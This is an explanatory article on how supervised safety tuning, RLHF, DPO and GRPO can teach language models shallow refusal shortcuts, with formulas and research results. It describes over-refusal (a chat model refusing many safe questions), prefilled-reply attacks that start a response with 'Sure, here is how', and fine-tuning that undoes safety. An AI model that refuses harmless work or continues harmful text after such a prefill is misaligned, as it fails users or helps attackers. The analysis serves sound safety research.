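# How RLHF and supervised safety tuning can teach language models shortcuts for refusing

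## How models are trained to refuse

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline requests for harmful help, such as instructions for building a weapon or breaking into a house. A model that has only learned to predict text from the web does not reliably decline such requests, so developers train it further. They first train it to imitate written refusals, then reward it for responses that people, or another model in their place, rate as better. People often call the whole process RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), although the term strictly covers only the reward stage.

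Safety training works on plain cases. A commercial chatbot asked how to make a bomb will usually refuse with a short apology. But a model can satisfy the same training with a shortcut, a decision rule that fits the training data and the usual tests but fails when the surface cue appears without the intended feature, or the reverse. For example, it might learn to apologise whenever a request contains an alarming word, and otherwise write much as it did before. Whether training encourages such a shortcut depends on what the training signals measure, which a few formulas define.

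In a made-up example, a user asks how to get through a neighbour's locked front door while the family is away. The model refuses with "I cannot help with that. Entering someone's home without permission is a crime and could put people in danger." The first two words, "I cannot", are the refusal opening, the first sentence is the refusal statement, and the second sentence is the rationale. The compliant alternative starts with "Sure, here is how" and gives working instructions.

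### Tokens, base models and KL divergence

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any prompt $x$ and any tokens written so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before that token. To generate text, the software draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats.

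Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make real text, mostly from the web, more probable token by token. The result is a base model, which continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model is given a question about the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Given the burglary request, a base model might produce more questions, a forum argument, or the instructions. It might also produce a refusal, since people on the web sometimes refuse requests.

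Later stages need a measure of how far training has moved a model. The usual one is the KL divergence, which averages the log of the ratio between new and old probabilities over the responses that the new model writes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the fixed reference model. The divergence is zero when the two assign the same probabilities to all responses. Suppose the reference model refuses the burglary request one time in ten, the new model refuses it nine times in ten, and the mix of wordings within each kind of response stays the same. The divergence is then $0.9\ln 9 + 0.1\ln\tfrac{1}{9}$, or about 1.76. Because the log of a product is a sum, the divergence is also a sum over token positions, so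 researchers can see where in a response two models differ as well as by how much.

### Imitating a written refusal

Supervised safety tuning comes first. It uses the same loss as pretraining on a much smaller and more deliberate set of texts, each a request paired with a response that someone judged good. Special markers separate the user's text from the assistant's, and, as Lambert explains, developers mask out the prompt so that the model learns to predict only the response. For the burglary example the loss is

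$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y$ is now the written refusal. A token to which the model already gives probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to this sum, and a token at probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Every token of the refusal has its own term, from "I" through to "danger", and the formula gives none of them a special weight.

Each term is also conditioned on the written text before it, so the term for "help" is conditioned on "I cannot". No term covers what should come next if the model has already begun with "Sure", because the written refusal never begins that way. Training on fixed data therefore corrects the model's predictions only at points along the written text.

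Safety examples make up a small part of the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) openly documents the pipeline behind the Allen Institute for AI's model family of the same name. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces most of that pipeline and lists about 2.1 million supervised examples, of which roughly 61,000, or 3 percent, come from the safety datasets CoCoNot and WildJailbreak. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which human-written safety data made up about 3 percent of the supervised set and 1 percent of the comparison data.

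### Scoring a whole response

The next stage uses human comparisons, because writing good responses is slow and people often find it easier to pick the better of two. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, set the pattern that most later work follows. Developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations, collect human comparisons of its outputs, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

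A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt and a complete response. To turn numbers into preferences, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a rater prefers response $y_c$ to response $y_r$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

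The loss is minus the log of this probability, averaged over the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the burglary refusal scores 2.2 points above the compliant answer, the reward model predicts that raters will choose the refusal about 90 percent of the time. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change this prediction.

Supervised fine-tuning computes a loss for every token, but an RLHF comparison records only which of two complete responses the rater preferred, not which words decided the choice. If a rater chose a refusal, the data don't show whether it was because the refusal explained the danger or because it was short and polite.

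The score therefore measures different qualities depending on which comparisons the developers collect. Mu and colleagues tested a reward model trained only on helpfulness judgements of conversations without unsafe requests. On prompts that called for a refusal, its scores did not distinguish between ideal refusals, clumsy refusals and responses with disallowed content. For their human baseline, the researchers had annotators rate four responses per prompt from 1 to 7. A perfect refusal received a 7, a wordy or otherwise flawed one got less, and any response with disallowed content got a 1.

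### Reward minus distance

With a reward model in hand, the developers let the language model write its own responses to a set of prompts and train it to score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big(r(x,y)\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

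The objective is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. The reference is normally the model as it was after supervised tuning, not the base model. A reward model is only accurate on text that resembles its training comparisons, so without the penalty the language model would learn to produce odd text that scores well for bad reasons. The penalty also keeps the responses from collapsing into one high-scoring answer.

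The best possible solution has a simple form, which makes the effect of the objective easier to picture:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. Training reweights the responses the reference model could already give. Take the reward gap of 2.2 again, set $\beta$ to 0.5, and pretend that all refusals score alike and all compliant answers score alike. The odds of refusing then rise by a factor of $e^{4.4}$, or about 81, which is enough to carry a model from refusing one time in ten to refusing nine times in ten. Two refusals with the same score keep their old proportions, however different their reasoning.

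Actual training only approaches this solution, by trial and error. The model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the update makes the tokens of well-scored responses more likely. Researchers call this on-policy training because the responses come from the current model. In practice, they often come from a slightly older version, since large training systems generate text and update parameters in parallel. If the model starts with "Sure" and the score is low, the update addresses a mistake the model actually made, which imitating a fixed refusal can't do. But on-policy training covers only what the model writes. Once supervised tuning has taught it to open nearly every reply to a burglary request with "I cannot", replies with other openings become rare in the sample, and the model gets little training on them.

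### Learning from pairs without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best solution also works backwards. If a model is the best response to some reward, then the reward must equal $\beta$ times the log of how much the model has raised or lowered each response's probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term cancels when two responses to one prompt go into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

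$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_c-\Delta_r)\big),\qquad \Delta_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $y_c$ is the burglary refusal, $y_r$ is the compliant text, and $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ are how much training has changed the log-probability of each. At the start, the model and its reference are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is $\ln 2$. Each update raises the probability of the refusal relative to that of the compliant text, and the updates shrink as the gap between $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ widens.

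The loss depends only on that gap, so it can drop even when both probabilities fall, as long as the compliant text's probability falls further. It can also drop while the refusal remains very unlikely. Suppose the reference model gives this exact refusal a probability of one in a billion, which is not unusual for a text of that length. Training then makes the refusal a hundred times more likely and the compliant text a hundred times less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the loss drops to about 0.01, so the pair looks almost perfectly learned. But the refusal still has a probability of only one in ten million, and the model can still comply in different words.

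Something like this seems to have happened to a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports a DPO run with near-perfect accuracy on its training pairs, after which the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. The paper attributes this to a small dataset working against a strong habit of complying. One weak model and 16 prompts are little evidence of how often DPO fails, but the result shows that a model can score almost perfectly on the training metric and still not refuse any of the harmful requests it is tested on.

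DPO normally uses a fixed set of response pairs, which vary in how closely they resemble the output of the model being trained. For *Olmo 3*, according to Lambert, the preferred responses came from a large Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a very small Qwen 3 model, so the model being trained wrote neither. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) instead samples answers from the model being trained, three for each harmful prompt and two for each benign one, and uses a system instruction to force one further refusal. These answers are on-policy when the model writes them, but become less so as training changes the model, unless new ones are sampled.

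### Groups of responses and written rules

Much recent reinforcement learning uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The model writes several responses to one prompt, a grader scores each, and each response's advantage is its score relative to the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

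Suppose the model answers the burglary request four times, refusing twice for a score of 1 and complying twice for a score of 0. The refusals get an advantage of $+1$ and the compliant answers $-1$. In the usual form, every token in a response receives that response's advantage, so "I", "cannot", "crime" and "danger" in a refusal are all reinforced equally. (The older algorithm PPO trains an extra network to estimate credit token by token, although the reward model still gives its score only at the end of the response.) If all four responses refuse and get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. The KL penalty could still have an effect, but Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have dropped it.

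The grader need not be a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Mu and colleagues wrote their safety policy as a list of yes-or-no propositions about a response, for instance that it contains a short apology, that it states an inability to comply, or that it uses judgmental language. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition is true, and the total reward adds these up alongside the ordinary helpfulness score:

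$$R_{\mathrm{total}}(x,y)=R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

They fitted the weights $w_i$ so that ideal refusals rank above flawed ones, and flawed ones rank above forbidden content. When a request calls for what they call a hard refusal, the ideal response is a brief apology and a statement of inability, with little else. The burglary refusal above would fall short because it has no apology.

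*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the reward that OpenAI used to train GPT-5. One grader scores how well the response follows the written policy, $s$, and another scores how helpful it is, $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product, $r=h\cdot s$. If a response gives full burglary instructions, $s=0$ and the reward is 0. A bare "I can't help with that" is safe but not very helpful, so it gets a lower reward than a refusal that gives reasons and suggests a lawful alternative.

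### What the losses leave out

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured unsafe answers at successive checkpoints of *Olmo 3*, an open 7-billion-parameter model, which shows roughly what each training stage contributed. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the rate of unsafe answers was 39.0 percent for the base model and 3.0 percent after supervised tuning of the Instruct version. It rose after DPO, then fell to 3.9 percent after reinforcement learning. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4 percent to 4.8 percent after supervised tuning and ended at 9.8 percent. Most of the reduction in this model therefore came from supervised tuning, although this isn't a fair comparison of the methods because the stages used different data and most of the DPO pairs had nothing to do with safety.

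None of these losses specifies why the model should refuse a request or how far into a response the refusal must hold. In the supervised loss, the sentence about crime and danger is just more tokens to predict. The reward model's score and the DPO gap could fit many reasons for preferring the refusal, including that it starts with "I cannot".

OpenAI's two methods are a partial exception, because they use a written policy during training. Graders use it to score responses, and in the supervised stage that Yuan and colleagues describe, the model learns to imitate reasoning that refers to the policy before giving an answer. The policy still affects the model's parameters only through text to imitate or scores for finished responses. Designers can add reasons to the training data, or examples in which a response starts to comply and then stops, but the training formulas don't require either.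 A model that has learned to answer the burglary request with "I cannot" can have a very low loss even if it would continue after "Sure, here is how".

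## What counts as a shortcut in safety training

In the classic example of a shortcut, a neural network learns to label photographs of cows by detecting grass, because most of the ones it was trained on show cows standing on grass. The network does well on test photographs from the same collection but may miss a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes many such failures and explains how a shortcut differs from other decision rules.

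Geirhos and colleagues narrow down the possible rules in steps. Many rules fit the training examples, but some of those fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. The rules that pass include both detecting grass and the intended rule, detecting the animal. Only examples that differ systematically from the training data, such as cows on beaches, can separate the two. To choose such examples, a researcher has to know which rule the developers intended, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that this is "in the eye of the beholder".

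Refusal training is meant to teach a model, roughly, to decline when an answer would help someone do serious harm, and to keep declining however the response begins. The usual test is a list of plainly harmful requests that closely resemble the training requests. A model can pass that test by reacting to surface features of the request, or by changing only the first words of its response.

### Cue shortcuts and opening shortcuts

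With a cue shortcut, wording or formatting in the request sets off the refusal. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, split a request $X$ into the user's intent $C$ and surface features $S$, which go along with refusal in the training data but don't determine whether the request is harmful:

$$X=(C,S),\qquad S=S_{\mathrm{fmt}}\cup S_{\mathrm{lex}}$$

The lexical part, $S_{\mathrm{lex}}$, contains words such as "exploit" and "vulnerability". A model that relies on them will refuse a student who asks how a long-patched exploit worked. The formatting part, $S_{\mathrm{fmt}}$, contains the markers that chat software puts around a user's message. A model that relies on these refuses too little when they are missing. When Liu and colleagues removed the markers and left the instruction unchanged, safety-trained models resisted harmful requests less well across several benchmarks.

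One shortcut is to change mainly how a response begins. Training makes the model much more likely to start with "I cannot" but leaves most of its later predictions close to the base model's. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment and report signs of it in Llama and Gemma models. The shortcut works in ordinary use because text that starts with a refusal usually goes on refusing, a pattern the base model has already learned from the web.

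This fits the definition of a shortcut if each next-token prediction counts as a separate decision, with the response so far as part of the input. In training, a harmful request and a refusal opening nearly always occur together, so a model can do well by continuing from whatever opening is already there. Some interfaces let users write the first words of the model's reply. If a user sends the burglary request and starts the reply with "Sure, here is how", the request no longer appears with its usual opening, and a model with the shortcut continues from the user's opening.

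A model can have either shortcut without the other. It might distinguish a burglar from a homeowner who has lost the key, yet still give the burglar instructions once its response begins with "Sure". Another model might refuse the homeowner because the request contains the word "locked", and keep refusing at every position in the response.

### Reward hacking, over-refusal and learned style

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't want. Geirhos and colleagues treat it as a kind of shortcut learning and mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead paused the game to avoid losing. Qi and colleagues describe promoting refusal openings as a "shortcut or reward hacking scheme". However, the Tetris program misbehaves in the games that determine its score, while a model that answers the burglary request with "I cannot" does what the rater wanted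 and fails only in cases that nobody scored.

A cue shortcut is one possible cause of over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to build a weapon in Minecraft, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6 percent. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. But without the system prompt, the same model fully refused only 14 percent, so the instructions also mattered. Developers may also choose some over-refusal. Röttger and colleagues suggest that it could be worth refusing to describe a massacre for a TV show if this stops people from getting harmful answers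 by presenting their requests as fiction.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later tuning mostly teaches it which style or format to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, only 13 of which involved toxic or malicious prompts. The model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts, though it did worse when the malice was implicit.

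Even if the hypothesis is true of refusal, refusal need not be a shortcut. If a model has already learned to recognise a plan for a burglary in pretraining, a little tuning might teach it to refuse when it recognises one, and that refusal could be robust.

Critics of the hypothesis took it to predict that performance would level off after very little tuning, and found that on many tasks it doesn't. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that both sides were relying on undefined terms. They replace these with the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches performance $\delta$ on a task $T$, given the weights $\theta$ of a model:

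$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

According to this version of the hypothesis, a pretrained model makes short programs sufficient for many otherwise complex tasks. A program can contain training examples, extra parameters or a prompt. In tests on mathematics, translation and instruction following, about 151 kilobytes could be enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. The tests didn't cover safety. A short program can encode a good rule as easily as a bad one, so a small change isn't evidence that a model has learned a shortcut.

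### How much of safety tuning is restyling

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part directly. They define superficial knowledge as what a model can gain by simply restyling its tokens, without changing how it processes the relationships between them. A language model's inner layers turn the text so far, $x_t$, into a vector $f(x_t)$, and a final matrix $W$ turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues kept the base model's inner layers fixed and added a trainable correction to the final matrix:

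$$\hat{l}_t=(W_b+\Delta W_b)\,f_b(x_t)$$

They trained the correction $\Delta W_b$ to minimise the KL divergence between the corrected base model's next-token probabilities and those of the finished chat model. They counted whatever the corrected base model still couldn't reproduce as deeper knowledge. The table gives their results for Llama 2. The harmful-answer rate is the share of responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that a GPT judge gave the worst possible score.

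| Measure | Size | Base model | Base model with correction | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful answers | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| School mathematics, correct | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School mathematics, correct | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

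Across the two model sizes, the correction recovered 58 percent of the chat model's gain in mathematics, 78 percent of its gain in truthfulness and all of its gain in safety. In Mistral 7B, it cut the rate of harmful answers from 92 to 12 percent, compared with 6 percent for the fully tuned version. The corrected base model was very close to the chat model for roughly the first ten tokens of a response, and less close after that.

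Training on LIMA's small dataset did much worse. Afterward, the 7B Llama model gave harmful answers 84 percent of the time, more often than the base model. So a small correction to a model's outputs can be enough to make it safe on this test, but not every small set of examples produces that correction.

The safety result doesn't show whether the correction relies on intent or on surface cues. "Superficial" here means that safety needed no new processing in the inner layers, which is compatible with a refusal based on intent. The vector $f_b(x_t)$ depends on the whole request and everything written so far, so if the base model already represents the difference between a burglar and a locked-out homeowner, the correction can use it. However, the 100 test requests came from the same benchmark as the 421 used to train and validate the correction, and a cue shortcut would pass this kind of same-source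 test.

### Three meanings of "deep"

People who call for deeper safety training may want different things. For Qi and colleagues, deep alignment means that a model can recover after a harmful opening, so depth refers to position in the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures depth by how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe responses at each position. Between positions 20 and 100, its staged version of DPO suppressed these tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. A model could score well on this measure and still refuse harmless requests because they mention a word such as "lock".

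Depth can also mean that the refusal rests on the intent of the request. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, suspect that refusals usually don't rest on intent, and that models match surface signs of harm without reasoning about it. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the outputs of attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. In two chat models, the probes separated safe from unsafe answers almost perfectly at every layer. Probes for true and false answers to reasoning problems stayed near chance through the first 11 layers, and their accuracy rose above 60 percent only later. They then disabled the 10 percent of heads in those early layers whose outputs had given the best reasoning accuracy. The reasoning probes fell to chance, while the safety probes stayed near 100 percent. They report that ordinary safety and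 reasoning benchmarks support the same conclusion.

This is some evidence that refusal doesn't need the mechanisms used for those reasoning problems. It's weaker evidence that refusal doesn't depend on intent, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use when deciding whether to refuse, and recognising that someone wants to rob a neighbour may not take much reasoning.

In the strictest sense, safety training is deep only if it changes what the model can produce at all. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training leaves harmful abilities in place and only makes the model less likely to use them. An experiment by Chen and colleagues is consistent with this. They fine-tuned the 7B Llama chat model on a small dataset known to undo safety training, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 0 to 96 percent. A linear correction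 to the model's output scores then reduced the rate to 8 percent. Presumably neither step taught the model much about the harmful subjects. By this standard, nearly all refusal training is shallow, even when the resulting refusals track intent perfectly and hold at every position.

### Hard cases

"How can I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a computer program. Röttger and colleagues pair "kill a Python process" with "kill a person", which keeps the alarming word but changes the meaning. A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the word. Even if it answers the first and refuses the second, it may only have learned an exception for computer processes. Röttger and colleagues point out that failing such a test reveals a weakness, but passing it doesn't establish a general strength. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a model that summarises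 its planned answer, checks whether the plan is safe, and then explains the commands for stopping the process. That is better evidence than an answer alone, provided the written check affects the decision.

A model takes a shortcut when a single word determines whether it refuses, whatever else the request contains, even if that word does predict harm. Suppose one request in ten is harmful, and the word "ransomware" appears in 60 percent of harmful requests and 2 percent of harmless ones. A request containing the word is then about 77 percent likely to be harmful, so a model that ignored it would lose useful evidence. But suppose the user also asks how to remove the ransomware from a laptop, wording that is ten times as common in harmless requests as in harmful ones. If the two clues are otherwise independent, the probability of harm drops to 25 percent, and a model that relies only on the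 word would miss this. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same mistake in image classifiers that label a cat with elephant-skin texture as an elephant. Texture does help identify an animal, but these classifiers largely ignore shape.

A model can refuse for the right reason but only at the start of its response. It recognises a burglary plan and says "I cannot", yet would give the instructions if its reply began with "Sure". *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that such a model may still recognise harm while it is writing harmful text. When the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through a response, the model's internal states at those tokens clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation was better further into the response. Although the model's refusal responds to the user's intent, it counts as an opening shortcut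 if the developers wanted the model to refuse even after its reply had begun to comply.

An early decision isn't always a defect. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment, commit to a decision, and only then reply. The trained model differs from the untrained one mainly during the assessment and around the decision, and the two converge afterwards. Overwriting the decision made replies safer in some cases and less safe in others. The training therefore concentrates its changes early by design, and the reply depends on an assessment instead of a stock phrase. The decision would still be a weak point if an attacker could write it for the model.

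### Can an optimal solution be a shortcut?

A rule that is optimal for the training objective can arguably still be a shortcut, because shortcuts fail by the developers' standard rather than the objective's. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, with the stars always in two corners of the image and the moons in the other two. The network learned the locations. This is a textbook case of a shortcut, even though the location rule fits the training data perfectly and nothing in the data favours shape over location.

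The other answer is that "shortcut" wrongly blames the model for avoiding a harder solution, when the training never required one. On this view, the word should be kept for cases where a better solution scores higher but the optimiser fails to reach it. Qi and colleagues lean towards this picture when they describe refusal openings as a local optimum. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also examines the optimiser, and derives conditions under which gradient descent on supervised and DPO losses mostly changes the early tokens.

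Which description fits depends on the objective. The supervised loss on written refusals has no term for what follows "Sure", so a model that goes on to give burglary instructions can still be optimal. Under the reward objective with a KL penalty, a model that never refuses after opening with "Sure" is not quite optimal. Suppose the reference model, having written "Sure, here is how", refuses one time in a hundred before giving any harmful information, and suppose such a response scores as well as an ordinary refusal. With the earlier reward gap of 2.2 and $\beta$ of 0.5, the exact optimum raises the odds of refusing at that point by a factor of 81, so the optimal model would do so about 45 percent of the time. But a model that never does so loses very little reward if it hardly ever opens with "Sure".

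The first answer is closer to how Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut", but the second matters for choosing a remedy. If the loss on the written refusals is already as low as it can go, more training on them won't correct what the model does after "Sure".

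## Evidence that refusal is concentrated in the first words of a response

The training losses allow a model to learn little more than how to begin a refusal. The main evidence that real models come close to such shallow alignment is a 2024 paper that Qi and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025.

They use an extreme case to show how little such training has to change. Let $h$ be a harmful response, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest. Then

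$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

If training reduces the first factor to zero, the whole response has probability zero, even if the second factor stays at one. A user who asks for the burglary instructions will never see them, but the model would still write them in full if its reply got past the first token.

Ordinary refusal tests can't detect whether refusal is concentrated in the first words of a response. Researchers have to compare the trained model with its base model at points in a response that the trained model would rarely reach by itself.

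### Giving a base model the opening

Qi and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each alongside its chat version. They chose these models because they considered the safety training the closest among open models to that of commercial systems. The test requests came from HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmful.

The chat models nearly always began their refusals with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases, and Gemma's chat version began with "I am unable" in 96.7 percent. When asked how to break into someone's house, the Llama model gave a 325-token refusal that began "I cannot fulfill your request". This uniformity is weak evidence of a shortcut, since a model that thoroughly understood the danger might also refuse immediately in stock words.

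In a more informative experiment, the researchers began the responses of the base models, which had no safety training, with the first few words of a refusal and let the models continue. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
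| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Without a supplied opening, the chat versions of Llama and Gemma scored 0 percent and 2.1 percent. So five or six words were enough to make a model without safety training look about as safe on this benchmark as one with it. The longest opening probably worked best because "but I cannot" leaves few natural ways to continue except by refusing, while almost anything can follow an apology alone.

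However, all the requests in this test were harmful. A base model that has to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" would presumably refuse the locked-out homeowner as well. A chat model has to learn at least when to use the opening, and the experiment doesn't show how it does that. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) partly addresses this question with the base version of Olmo 3 7B and the safe and unsafe questions of XSTest. Short openings changed how often the model refused both kinds of question. A full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay" moved the base model towards the more selective refusals of the chat version, even though this opening contains no refusal. In the examples, the model reasoned about the request before responding, and described an unsafe one as "a serious and illegal question". Some of the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe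 ones therefore seems to exist before any safety training, and the right opening can elicit it.

*ShallowDefend* found a similar effect in models that already follow instructions. It asked two chat models to write down a decision before replying, then replaced that decision with the word "REFUSE" in the last turn of 104 conversations. Both models gave a safe reply every time, even without the paper's own training.

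These experiments establish that a shortcut is available, because if a few words can turn a base model's response into a refusal, training can get most of the benefit by making those words more likely. Qi and colleagues rely on a second measurement to show that training did only this, which these experiments leave open.

### Measuring the difference at each position

They first needed responses in which the refusal had already failed. A jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one that no longer refused, wrote a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. The researchers then fed these answers to the chat model and its base model, and at every position compared the two models' probabilities for the next token. The average divergence at position $k$ is

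$$\overline{D}_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x_i,y_{i,<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x_i,y_{i,<k})\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an instruction, $y_{i,<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that point, and $N$ is the number of answers. Neither model writes anything here. Both only predict the next token of a text that someone else has written, so the comparison is between the models and not between two different responses.

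Suppose the chat model would start with a refusal 95 percent of the time and the base model 5 percent of the time. If we count only whether the model refuses, the divergence at the first position is about 2.65. Twenty tokens later, the text is partway through a list of steps for getting through the neighbour's door. If both models would continue the list in the same way, the divergence there is close to zero.

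For both Llama and Gemma, the measured KL divergence is much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues describe this as most of the KL "budget" going to the opening of the response. They argue that this shallowness helps explain several known weaknesses of refusal, including how easily later fine-tuning can erode it. Later work, including *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026), derives the pattern from the gradients of the training objectives.

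*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also compares aligned and base models on harmful questions, but it uses safe responses that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote. This is a good way to find the words that make up a refusal. It can't show what safety training still does once a response has become harmful, which is why Qi and colleagues used harmful answers.

### How much the curve can show

The curve could fall for reasons unrelated to safety. The first few words of any text narrow what can come next, so any two competent models will tend to agree more after them. A chat model also differs from its base model in tone and formatting, and many of those differences appear at the start of a reply.

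*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check by counting, at each position in the response, the tokens to which the base model assigned a higher probability than the aligned model did. For harmful requests, the count fell from about 45 at the start of the response to 35 from position 15 onwards, and for ordinary instructions it fell from 30 to 25. The most common of these tokens were punctuation, formatting marks and everyday words, with little harmful content among them. By this measure, at least some of the decline is unrelated to refusing.

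A curve of divergence by position also doesn't show whether early tokens differ because they come early or because they include words, such as "cannot", that would differ anywhere in the response. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a way to separate the two effects, which is to take a token's average divergence and subtract the average divergence of all tokens at the positions where it appears. It applies this method to a single model with and without an added safety context, which is a different comparison from Qi's.

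Qi and colleagues ran a better control by further training the Llama chat model on recovery examples, in which a response begins harmfully and then turns to a refusal. After this training, the model's predictions late in the same harmful answers differed much more from the base model's. So the original chat model agreed with the base model at late positions because safety training had changed its predictions so little there, not because the text made agreement inevitable.

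Even so, a model can refuse fairly often when the divergence is low. Suppose that, once a reply has begun with "Sure", the chat model has a 5 percent chance at each token of switching to a refusal, and the base model a 0.1 percent chance. The divergence at each position is only about 0.15, compared with 2.65 at the first token in the earlier illustration, which would look like a collapse on a graph. But over the next 20 tokens, the chat model would switch to a refusal about 64 percent of the time, and the base model about 2 percent.

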